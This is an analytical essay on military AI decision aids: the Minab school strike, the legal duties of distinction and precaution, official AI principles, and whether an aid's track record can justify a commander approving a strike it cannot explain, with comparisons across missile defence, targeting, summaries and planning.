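Armies often call civilian deaths in such cases tragic mistakes, and *Mistakes in War* (2024) examines whether a mistaken killing can ever be a crime. The legal debate about Minab is a good test of this question because almost everyone assumes the officers believed the target was a naval base.

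Lawyers disagree about whether the strike on the Iranian school violated the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that it probably did not, assuming the strike was an honest mistake. Just Security considers the strike a violation on its face because the target must actually be military, although under the American version of the rule a reasonable good-faith belief that it is military would be enough. The rule of proportionality is little help to the victims, because if officers expected no children in the building, they had no deaths to weigh against the military advantage.

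The sources agree much more on precautions. Opinio Juris argues that the strike almost certainly violated the duty to take them. Just Security reasons that the site was fixed, the data were years old, and public satellite images showed the building's change of use. Gbele, citing the lawyer Marko Milanovic, similarly argues that checking was feasible because journalists identified the school from open sources. An article in Lawfare adds that calling the strike a mistake doesn't excuse a failure to keep lists of protected sites up to date. These arguments depend on whether somebody checked the date and reliability of the data, not on whether anyone could explain an AI system.

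The US military has lawyers in its targeting process, but Just Security notes that a legal review based on the same outdated record wouldn't have found the error. A lawyer who reviews the truck strike from the aid's label alone wouldn't find an error in the label either.

To convict a commander under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States hasn't joined, prosecutors would normally have to prove intent and knowledge, not just negligence. Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to prove that the officer negligently failed to perform a duty they knew or should have known about.

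In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the mission traced the Minab attack to a reckless failure to verify the target. He thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) also disputes the mission's reasoning, though it treats US war crimes elsewhere in the conflict as beyond doubt. The US government did not respond to the mission's questions.

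The difference between negligence and recklessness depends largely on what the commanders knew. Just Security's analysis, from March, assumed that nobody had specifically warned them about the school. CNN later reported that commanders had bypassed general warnings. Those warnings may not prove that anyone knew about this building, but they make it harder to argue that the commanders had no reason to doubt the record. Reliability information has the same effect in the truck case. Commanders who ignore their army's warning that the aid often fails under trees have a much weaker claim to an honest mistake.

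Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system misidentified the school. They argue that AI moved faulty intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and reduced the opportunities to verify it. If an army chooses an aid that nominates 1,000 targets a day, it has less time to check each one, and its lawyers might argue that more checking wasn't "feasible". It would be strange if an army could reduce its duty to verify targets by buying faster software. The Yugoslavia report's requirement of an effective system for evaluating targets is a good reason to reject this argument, at least when the army could have started with fewer targets.

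### What official policies require users to understand

Governments have also written policies for military AI. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in 2020, including that AI should be "traceable" and "reliable". The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A drone that cues targets to its operator could fall under the directive, but a separate decision aid at headquarters probably wouldn't. NATO adopted similar principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The United Kingdom published its own principles in 2022 and a directive on how to apply them, JSP 936, in 2024.

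| Text | On reliability | On understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles | Well-defined uses, with testing within those uses throughout the system's life | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts | Trained operators can readily understand the interface, and learn what the system can and can't do |
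| NATO principles | Well-defined uses, with testing within those uses throughout the system's life | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent |
| UK principles | Systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Relevant people appropriately understand systems and their outputs |

All four texts call for something like a reliability envelope, and the Pentagon and NATO principles tie testing to defined uses, much as Boothby does, but the texts differ more on understanding. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle is mostly about understanding the system, so a good briefing with proper documentation could satisfy it. The directive comes closer to Wood's view that soldiers should learn a system's limits through training. NATO calls its principle "explainability and traceability", but the principle covers applications in general. Only the British text mentions outputs, so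 a British officer has the best grounds for asking why the aid marked this particular truck. But the ministry could reply that a general grasp of how the aid produces its marks is "appropriate" understanding.

These texts are policies, so the governments that issued them can change them without anyone else's consent. Their wording may also be a poor guide to daily practice. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" on the way to an "AI-first" force, in a speech that Völkerrechtsblog quotes.

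*Responsible by Design*, the non-binding 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert group set up by the Dutch government, recommends that states build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the design stage onwards. A paper by HCSS (2025), the Hague think tank that serves as the commission's secretariat, examines whether the principles proposed for military AI match existing law or add to it. The reliability principles mostly match it, since a state that has never tested a weapon in its intended use can hardly know whether the weapon is indiscriminate. A duty to understand individual outputs would add to the law, because nothing in Articles 36, 50, 51 or 57 requires a commander to know why a source identified a target, as long as the commander has done everything feasible to check whether the source was right.

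## Can a track record justify approving an output the commander cannot explain?

Whether an approval is morally justified is a separate question from whether it is lawful. The truck beside the farm is too easy a test of moral justification, because only about one mark in twenty is right there and a commander who goes by the aid's record will refuse. A truck on the supply road, where 95% of the marks are right, is a harder case. Suppose the aid marks one that will reach a tunnel in a minute or two, and nobody can say why. The drone has no time for another pass.

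### The case for approving

The argument for approving the strike has four premises:

1. People often act rightly on sources whose workings nobody can explain.
2. The reliability of those sources is what justifies this.
3. If people act better on the reasons they already have by following a source than by judging alone, they should follow it.
4. The aid is that reliable about trucks like this one.

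Doctors often use treatments they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues that where people know few of the causes, as in medicine, careful testing deserves more trust than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London grants that a structural engineer should be able to explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know most of the causes involved. Using a neural network to identify army trucks is probably closer to medicine than to bridge-building.

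London objects to choosing an interpretable medical system over a more accurate one, since the extra errors harm patients. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends this preference against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice". Blackman's review of the medical debate advises against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

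London also says that hospitals should use a system only for the specific tasks on which people have tested it, and should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients. An army can meet the first condition, but nobody has published a comparison of strikes made with and without an aid. The medical examples also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes lithium hopes to benefit from it and can usually refuse it, while the driver of the truck can neither expect to benefit from a strike nor refuse it. So medicine shows that a decision can be justified without an explanation, but not that a good record entitles someone to impose the remaining risk on a stranger.

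Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, explain why reliability might be enough to justify believing the results of a computer simulation. Simulations run through too many steps for a person to inspect them all, so if justified belief required such an inspection, scientists could never justifiably believe a simulation's results. Durán and Formanek instead propose *computational reliabilism*, on which a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

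Ordinary reliabilism would allow a commander to believe the aid's marks as long as the aid was in fact reliable, even if nobody had tested it. Durán and Formanek also want people to have reasons for thinking so, and they discuss four sources of such reasons:

- *Verification and validation* are checks that the software correctly implements its model and that its results match the world.
- *Robustness analysis* looks for results on which different models agree.
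- A history of successes and failures shows how the method has done so far.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though they consider it weak by itself.

They think the account could extend to other uses of computers if people have suitable methods, but some of the methods work badly for the truck aid. Engineers can verify a weather simulation against the equations it is supposed to solve. No one has an equation for what an army truck looks like, so engineers must check the aid almost entirely by validating it against labelled images. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence here, because models trained on the same images can share a shortcut, as Li and colleagues' eight networks did.

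*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies the same approach to medical AI. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to algorithms in general, using the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Someone who relied on seeing its workings would have a justification for believing that a given suspect was a criminal, even though evidence of its reliability would show that it was too unreliable to justify that belief. A commander who approves a strike because the heat map covers the right parts of the truck could make the same mistake. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) is cautious about what reliability does justify. It argues that a process's reliability gives people reasons to use its outputs in deciding what to do, but that defeaters can cancel those reasons, which is a weaker claim than that reliability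 gives a commander a reason to fire.

### Following a better judge

Moving from believing the aid to acting on it requires an account of when people should let someone else's judgement replace their own. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's two conditions. People must do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. And getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself.

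Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well can follow the ban without judging its merits, because the board is better placed to do so. On Raz's view, the ban then replaces the member's own reasons for and against water toys.

The truck aid gives advice, not orders, but Raz thought following expert advice can work in a similar way. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes the corresponding view about software, *AI preemptionism*, and the *track-record argument* for it. According to this argument, if a system reliably outperforms its users, they become less accurate when they compromise between its outputs and their own judgments.

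This argument leaves out the difference between striking a civilian vehicle and sparing a military one, as the supply road example shows. Of every 1,000 vehicles there, the aid marks 475 as military, and 25 of those are civilian. Suppose a commander who looks at the video judges 84% of them correctly, the rate for trucks in Maven's human comparison group, and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the aid. If the commander always follows the aid, 450 of the 475 decisions are right. If the commander strikes only when their own judgment agrees with the aid's, they spare 72 military vehicles, and only 399 decisions are right. The track-record argument predicts this loss, but the cautious commander strikes 4 civilian vehicles instead of 25.

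Raz's test covers all the reasons that apply to the commander, but accuracy gives equal weight to sparing a farmer and missing an army truck. If striking a civilian truck is more than about three and a half times as bad as missing a military one, the commander should still use their own judgement, even though the aid is more accurate. This works only if the commander's second look is independent of the aid. The second look takes only seconds, so the commander can do it before the truck reaches the tunnel.

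Lange also rejects AI preemptionism. In his view a user should normally defer to a system of proven superiority, but should withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

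A commander could check all four without knowing why the aid marked the truck, but would need the aid's reliability envelope, reports of its recent errors and a record of its inputs. Lange thinks few current AI systems would qualify for this kind of deference.

### Relying on the aid and striking the truck

On Raz's account, the commander decides whether to rely on the aid and leaves the question about the truck to it. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". This is awkward for the developers who emphasise that a person makes the final decision, because that person may have decided only that the software is good enough.

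Asking what would have changed the commander's mind can show whether the commander made a decision about this truck or only adopted a policy that covered it. If only a worse error rate would have mattered, the commander adopted a policy. The commander was also deciding about this truck if a child's bicycle on top of the load would have stopped the strike. Someone who relies on the aid can do both, but only by checking the video for such things.

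In either case the commander is responsible for this strike. Owens gives the example of a soldier ordered to confiscate a car, who can refer the angry owner to the officer who gave the order. On Owens's view, obeying a binding command transfers responsibility to the person who gave it. Following advice doesn't transfer responsibility, so a patient who follows a doctor's advice still answers for having followed it. The aid only advises, and nobody could blame it anyway. If headquarters orders commanders to strike every truck with a score above 90%, then on Owens's account much of the responsibility moves to the people at headquarters, not to the aid.

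The aid's record also covers only part of what the commander has to decide. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking account of nearby civilians. London discusses a medical network with a similar limitation. It accurately predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk, but their risk was low only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network would have been a terrible guide to which patients could do without that care. Similarly, the record on the supply road concerns only whether trucks are military. The commander needs other grounds for judging whether people are walking beside this truck, and whether destroying it is worth the danger to them.

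### Is the record evidence about this truck?

Even on whether the truck is military, 95% may seem the wrong kind of evidence. Courts have a similar problem with statistics about groups. In 1986 the philosopher Judith Thomson discussed the case of Mrs Smith, who is injured at night when she swerves to avoid a weaving cab and hits a parked car. Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs in the town, and one other firm runs the rest. The cab was therefore more likely than not Red Cab's, which is the usual standard in a civil case. Yet most people think a court shouldn't make Red Cab pay on that evidence alone. Raising its share of the cabs to 95% doesn't seem to help much. But suppose the two firms are the same size, and a witness who is right about colours 95% of the time reports that the cab was red. The probability is also 95%, and most people would accept that evidence.

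Thomson argues that the cab's colour caused the witness's report, while the firm's share of the cabs has no such connection to the accident. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference in terms of *sensitivity*. If the cab had been green, the witness would probably have given a different report, but Red Cab's share would have been the same.

Suppose that 95% of the vehicles on a certain road after dark are military, and an army strikes one of them for that reason alone. This is like making Red Cab pay because of its size, since the army would have struck a baker's van just the same. On the supply road, where only half the vehicles are military, the aid's mark raises the probability that a truck is military to 95%. The image of this particular truck caused the mark, and the aid leaves 95% of civilian trucks there unmarked, so it would probably not have marked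 a baker's van. The mark is more like the witness's report, and the commander can use the aid's record to judge how reliable it is. This is a good reply to the objection that approving a strike on a marked truck condemns it by statistics.

But a track record justifies approval only if the mark itself provides most of the evidence that a truck is military. Suppose that on the road where 95% of the traffic is military, the aid performs as badly as it does under trees, detecting 70% of military trucks and wrongly marking 25% of civilian ones. About 98% of its marks would be right. That is higher than the figure for the supply road, but marking trucks at random would already be right 95% of the time. A mark multiplies the odds that a truck is military by 18 in open-road conditions and by less than 3 under trees. A commander who knows only the share of marks that are right can't see this difference,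 so testers should report the base rate and the error rates separately.

The reply is weaker when the aid uses shortcuts. If the aid marked this truck because of the mud around it, it would have marked a farmer's truck in the same spot, so the mark would be no more sensitive to who owns the truck than Red Cab's size is to who hit Mrs Smith. A false-alarm rate of 5% shows that the aid is sensitive on average. Whether it was sensitive this time depends on what caused the mark, and only a faithful explanation can show that. Courts don't know this about a witness either, but a lawyer can ask the witness where she stood and what colour the street lamps were.

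Enoch, Spectre and Fisher have a practical argument about courts that seems to apply to war too, even though a strike isn't a verdict. If courts decided cases by market share, a large firm would pay for accidents whether or not its own drivers had been careful, so it would have less reason to make them careful. Similarly, if an army strikes whatever uses a road, a driver can't protect himself by carrying onions instead of shells. He can only stay off the road, and he may not know that he needs to.

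### What the people harmed can ask for

The driver, or his family, might want an explanation, which an error rate does not provide. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to an explanation of the decisions institutions make about them, because they need one to look after their own interests. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns the reason can improve the next application or point out a mistake. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) similarly treats legitimacy as a relation between those who wield power through automated decisions and those subject to it, in areas such as university admissions, pre-trial detention and healthcare. If these arguments apply in war, an army satisfied with its aid's record may still owe the driver an explanation.

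An army can't send the driver its reasons and wait for his reply. Its best defence is that it can give them afterwards. If it stores the video, the aid's inputs and the software version, engineers can spend a week finding out what caused the mark, which the commander could never do. Wood also thinks explanations belong in this later investigation.

An explanation comes too late for the driver, since Vredenburgh's right is meant to let people act on what they are told. His family and neighbours could still act on one, but the US military's conduct after the strikes in Syria and Minab gives them little reason to expect it.

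The family may also want something other than the cause of the mark. "The network responded to tyre ruts" would tell them what went wrong, but nobody would offer it as a justification for the strike. The army would justify the strike by saying that the aid's marks on this road were right 95 times in 100, that the truck was about to disappear, and that there was no other way to check. These are real reasons, and the family can dispute some of them, for instance by asking whether the army could have waited at the other end of the tunnel. They can't dispute the 95% without the army's data. But if they learn that the aid responded to canvas covers, any farmer in the valley can reply that his truck has one too, and this might save the next driver.

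An army could also give part of the explanation in advance by announcing that it treats covered trucks on the supply road as military. Farmers could then uncover their trucks, but the enemy could do the same.

### Answering for the strike and arguing with the aid

A commander who knows the aid's record can give an investigator a better reason for approving the strike than "the aid is usually right," which sounds like a refusal to answer. They can describe the test conditions behind the 95%, explain why this truck fell within them, and say what they looked for on the video and why they couldn't wait. People accept such answers from an officer who relied on an experienced scout, without expecting the officer to explain how the scout's eyes work.

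Wood compares the user of an opaque system with a dog handler. He can distinguish six ways his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, from idle curiosity to interest in food that might be poisonous, and he knows when to put him on the leash. Strangers couldn't do this even with a written description, and Wood expects a handler to predict their own dog's behaviour better than an animal psychologist would. In his 2026 paper, Wood wants the people who will use a military AI system to take part in its training and try to trick or break it. They would then be responsible for what it does, as a handler is responsible for letting a combat dog off the leash.

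The comparison clarifies who is responsible, but it helps Wood's case against explanations less. Wood can tell why Buddy is sniffing from how fast and frantically he sniffs, and that reason determines what Wood does next. The aid's box looks the same whether the axles or the mud produced it, so a year of practice won't teach a commander to see the difference in a single case. Wood also acknowledges that familiarity doesn't always make pet owners better at predicting their animals, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. And a handler sees what the dog did after he let it go, while a commander often gets no such feedback.

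Wood's example of people and machines working together badly is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation between units, and thinks better communication would have prevented it. Nothing about the system was impossible to understand, which is a fair point against expecting explanations alone to prevent such disasters. But the case also suggests that the crew needed someone to challenge the identification before they fired.

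Arguing with the aid is harder than arguing with a colleague. The commander can ask a staff officer whether she knew about market day, but the truck aid only shows a box and a score. Lange points out that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt, and that a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without knowing which features the system relied on may stop using their own medical reasoning.

The usual reply is that the institution can scrutinise the aid on the commander's behalf. Testers look for its weaknesses, lawyers set limits on its use, and analysts compare its marks with other sources, so the commander needs only to know that these people have done their work. Armies routinely divide work this way. Commanders don't personally test their ammunition, for example.

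But the people who have the reasons must be able to reach the person who decides. At Minab, the analyst's note gave the institution a reason not to strike the school, but the officers who approved the strike apparently never saw it. In the case of the truck, the institution may not have a reason. Its testers know about trucks in general. If nobody has looked at this one and no software has recorded what the mark depended on, headquarters knows no more about it than the commander does, and an investigator a month later will have nothing to examine.

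## Which military decisions need which kind of knowledge?

Marking trucks on drone video is only one of the jobs that armed forces now give to software. The same headquarters may also have to shoot down missiles, read a summary of a hundred reports and choose a plan for next week. Nobody could collect the same knowledge for all of these tasks. Six features of a task largely settle which kind a commander needs:

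- *Repetition.* Testers can count errors only if they have many similar cases.
- *Visible outcomes.* Testers also have to find out which of the aid's answers were right.
- *Speed.* A commander with ten seconds can use only what someone worked out beforehand.
- *An enemy who adapts.* Error rates go out of date faster when someone is trying to make the aid fail.
- *Separate evidence.* A commander who has other information needs to know what the aid used, to avoid counting anything twice.
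- *Reversible harm.* If people can undo a mistake, they can act on weaker knowledge and learn from the result.

| | Missile defence | Target nomination | Summary by a language model | Recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task repeat? | Yes, with hundreds of similar missiles | Yes, with thousands of targets | Yes, though the documents change | Rarely in the same form |
| Does anyone see the outcome? | Usually, within minutes | Only if analysts investigate | Only if someone reads the sources | Only for the plan the commander chose |
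| How long does the commander have? | Seconds or minutes | Minutes for a truck, days for a building | Minutes or hours | An hour to several weeks |
| Can the enemy adapt? | Yes, with decoys or new flight paths | Yes, with camouflage | Yes, with planted reports | Yes, even in response to the plan |
| Does the commander have separate evidence? | Hardly any | Often | Yes, if the staff have other reports | A great deal, about the ground and their own forces |
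| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | No | Yes, until someone acts on the summary | Partly, until forces move |
| Most useful knowledge | Error rates for each condition | Error rates for each condition, and provenance | Provenance, and a check for omissions | The plan's assumptions, and what the tool ignores |

### Missiles and targets

Missile defence is the military task where knowing an AI decision aid's error rates comes closest to being enough. Lieutenant General Collins, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in 2026 that Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles in one barrage in April 2024, and more than 200 ballistic missiles that October. More attacks followed in 2025 and 2026.

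A ballistic missile's path follows well-understood physical laws, so software can predict where it will land. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) think predictions about human behaviour deserve much more scrutiny than predictions of this kind.

The crew also soon learns whether an interceptor has hit. By December 2021 the Missile Defense Agency had counted 92 successes in 112 attempts since 2001. That is 82%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 89%. But this rate pools four systems, and a crew needs the rate for its own system.

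In the seconds before an impact, nobody has time to read an explanation. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), also from CSET, reports that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Ships' crews enable the automatic setting of the Navy's last-resort defensive gun only under strict conditions. In these cases the commander's decision is whether to switch the automatic mode on, and they can base it on error rates.

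The missile interception rate doesn't measure how often a crew mistakes friendly aircraft for enemy ones, though. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets in March 2026, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024 (Toropin 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Toropin does not say whether people or software made the mistakes. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists aircraft as well as ballistic missiles among Patriot's targets, so a Patriot crew needs an error rate for identification too.

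Missed detections in missile defence are usually discovered, because the missile or drone arrives. An Army inquiry found that the Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait had evaded US defences (MPR News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses*, 2026). But if an aid fails to mark an army truck on a supply road, probably nobody will ever notice.

An error record takes more work to compile for target nomination than for interception, although target nomination happens just as often. The US struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The Army's version of Maven can store assessments of the damage from each strike, which could help testers count errors. But an analyst who confirms that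 a building has collapsed hasn't checked who was inside, so error rates for target nomination exist only where an army pays people to investigate. Because commanders often have other intelligence about a target, they also need to know which sources the AI's nomination came from.

### What a summary leaves out

A language model's summary can include something false or leave out something important. Links to the sources help a reader catch false statements but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no link.

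Omissions seem to be the larger problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage at which a planning staff reads everything and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. For each of ten invented crises, the models received ten to twelve documents and had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts.

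The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% when one document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer something that no document stated. About 60% of the failures were outright omissions and fewer than 2% were wrong or unsupported content, though the method left 28% unclassified. In one case, a table named seven partner governments, and the model cited it three times but wrote only "willing regional partners".

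The models also made a few of the errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Provenance would help here, because a reader who follows the link can see that the report was unconfirmed.

The 62% is hard to interpret because there is no human score to compare it with. The planners wrote no briefs of their own, since each brief takes a team a week or more. Four planners who graded the same 190 items agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they split two against two on 26 of them. The share of omissions is probably the more useful finding because it doesn't depend on a human score.

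Analysts can find omissions only by reading the sources, which they could do for a random sample of summaries. If they found no serious omission in 60, they could estimate by the rule of three that the rate is below about 5%. Who receives the summary also matters. Probasco and colleagues argue that nobody could responsibly give a senior commander a tool built to summarise reports for a trained intelligence officer, because the commander lacks the background to spot what is missing or wrong.

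### Why a one-off plan has no usable error rate

Suppose an aid recommends that a brigade cross a river by the southern bridge, but the commander chooses the northern one and the crossing succeeds. Nobody will know what would have happened in the south, so testers can't count the recommendation as right or wrong. If the commander follows the aid and the crossing succeeds, that doesn't show that the aid picked the better bridge, because fewer soldiers might have died at the northern one.

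There are also too few comparable cases to measure how often the aid fails. A staff that carried out ten of its plans without a failure could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 26%. Even that assumes the ten operations were comparable tests, though they were carried out against different enemies on different ground. And since commanders discard plans that look bad, the result would reflect the commander's judgment as well as the aid's performance.

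Testing the aid on easier questions doesn't show how reliable it is on harder ones. Herodotus writes that King Croesus of Lydia tested several oracles by asking what he was doing on a certain day, and Delphi answered correctly. Croesus then asked whether he should attack Persia, and the oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire.

A simulation can supply some of the missing cases, because a computer can run the rejected plan too. Probasco and colleagues think simulation works where people understand the mechanics and can test them, as with missiles and tanks, but is much less reliable for predicting human decisions. They compare predicting an enemy's next move with predicting an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors. A simulation could show whether a column would reach the southern bridge before dawn, but it would be a poor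 guide to whether the defenders would surrender.

### Judging a plan on its merits

A commander can often manage without an error rate for a plan, because the staff can check whether the bridge can carry a tank, whether there is enough fuel and whether the enemy has guns on the far bank. They can do this without knowing how the model produced the plan, just as a commander can accept a sergeant's good idea without asking how he thought of it. The value of a mark on a truck, by contrast, depends on how reliable the model is.

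The US Air Force has tested planning aids in experiments called DASH, in which software teams build tools in about two weeks and military operators use them on invented battle problems. In the second experiment, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude said some of the AI plans weren't completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

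The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the tools as about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, since the human plans may have had mistakes too.

The third experiment, in September 2025, had a more striking result. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the plans that people wrote, at about 19 minutes each, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article. The comparison flatters the software in several ways, some of which Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026):

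- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot some of what they had read.
- The developers of the best tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that their software could use them.
- The 97% is for the best of several tools. A commander would have to know in advance which one that was.

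Ohlund also said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is still a useful measure of how often a plan is sound on paper, which evaluators can judge from the plan itself. It doesn't give the chance that the plan would beat an enemy.

AI tools can produce plans faster than people can review them. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need five hours per problem. In practice, software would have to discard most of the solutions before anyone had judged them on their merits. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI advertises that its planning agents cut planning time by 36%, but that would not show that the plans are better.

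A staff that checks only the plan on the screen can also miss what the plan leaves out. In the MA-Bench tests, the models did worst at listing the information a commander still needs before deciding, meeting only 31% of the requirements. System understanding helps people notice such gaps. In the third DASH experiment, organisers added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't include it. A commander who knows that a tool ignores weather can ask how fog would affect the plan.

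### Who should know what, and what the commander should hear

Nobody on a staff has time to learn all of this, so the staff has to divide it. Testers should know how often and where the aid fails. Analysts should know the sources behind an output and what other intelligence exists. They should also look at a heat map or counterfactual when they have time, although Wood would leave that to engineers and investigators. The legal adviser needs to know what limits the aid's documents set and whether this use falls within them.

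Some questions don't depend on the aid. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser answer "should we?" A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of a local community, and neither an error rate nor a heat map helps a commander judge that risk.

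The commander needs the results of all this work on one page. If the aid's documents clear it only for open roads, the page for the truck beside the farm might look like this.

| Part of the briefing | What the commander would read | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Strike on a parked truck; answer needed in five minutes | Operations officer |
| Output | "Military", score 80%, which is not the chance that this truck is military | Analyst |
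| Record in similar cases | Under trees, the aid marks 70% of military trucks and 25% of civilian ones; here about one mark in twenty is right | Tester, with the analyst's base rate |
| Sources | Today's video for the mark; the written assessment also used yesterday's radio report | Analyst, from the aid's log |
| Warning signs | The heat map covers mud as well as canvas and axles, and tractors have churned up the farmyards nearby | Analyst, using the tester's list |
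| Other evidence | None so far | Analyst |
| Limits | Not cleared for use under trees; in doubt, the driver counts as a civilian | Legal adviser |
| Alternatives | Another drone pass takes two minutes; a patrol may be nearby | Operations officer |

The commander can read this record in under a minute. Testers write their part months earlier, and software can look it up once someone has entered that the truck is under trees. The record should appear next to the 80% score so that nobody reads the score without it.

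This briefing is a good reason to take another look, and the staff can also work out how strong the new evidence would have to be. Among marked vehicles here, 14 are military for every 245 that are civilian. On the supply road, 18 are military for every one that is civilian. For this truck to be as likely to be military as a marked truck there, the new evidence would have to be about 315 times as likely with an army truck as with a farm truck. Soldiers loading shells might be strong enough evidence, but a report of a supply unit somewhere in the valley would not be.

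A missile crew would need its briefing before the shift starts. For a summary, the commander should hear which sources the model had and who has read them. For a plan, the commander should hear its main assumptions, what the tool leaves out and which alternatives the staff rejected.

### The Georgetown recommendations

Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations for armed forces that use decision aids:

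1. Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which people may use an aid, and withdraw it when conditions change.
2. Operators should train on an aid's abilities and limits. Those involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination to qualify.
3. Leaders should certify units often, if not continuously, and share performance data with testers.
4. Units should have a responsible AI officer, modelled on safety officers, who teaches others and reports problems.
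5. Armed forces should record incidents and harms in a central store, and publish some of them.

These would help a lot with reliability and system understanding. The third and fifth would also supply some of the outcomes that target nomination lacks. They would matter most for software that recommends targets or ranks plans, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. But none of the five requires an aid to show the sources behind a single output, and a commander needs at least those sources to combine the output with other evidence.

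### Does dividing the knowledge leave anyone with the whole picture?

If only the tester knows about the mud, only the analyst about the tractors and only the lawyer about the rule on doubt, perhaps nobody knows enough to see that the mark is worth very little. The analyst's lost note about the school at Minab shows that this can happen without AI.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that AI will lead officers to cross-check less because they assume the software has already done it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes an Air Force experiment in May 2026 that chained together tools from different companies. One identified objects, one matched forces to them and one generated plans. Each company knows its own tool best. One captain said a task that had taken the team up to an hour now took about a fifth of that time. That leaves less time to notice a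 mistake that passes from one tool to the next.

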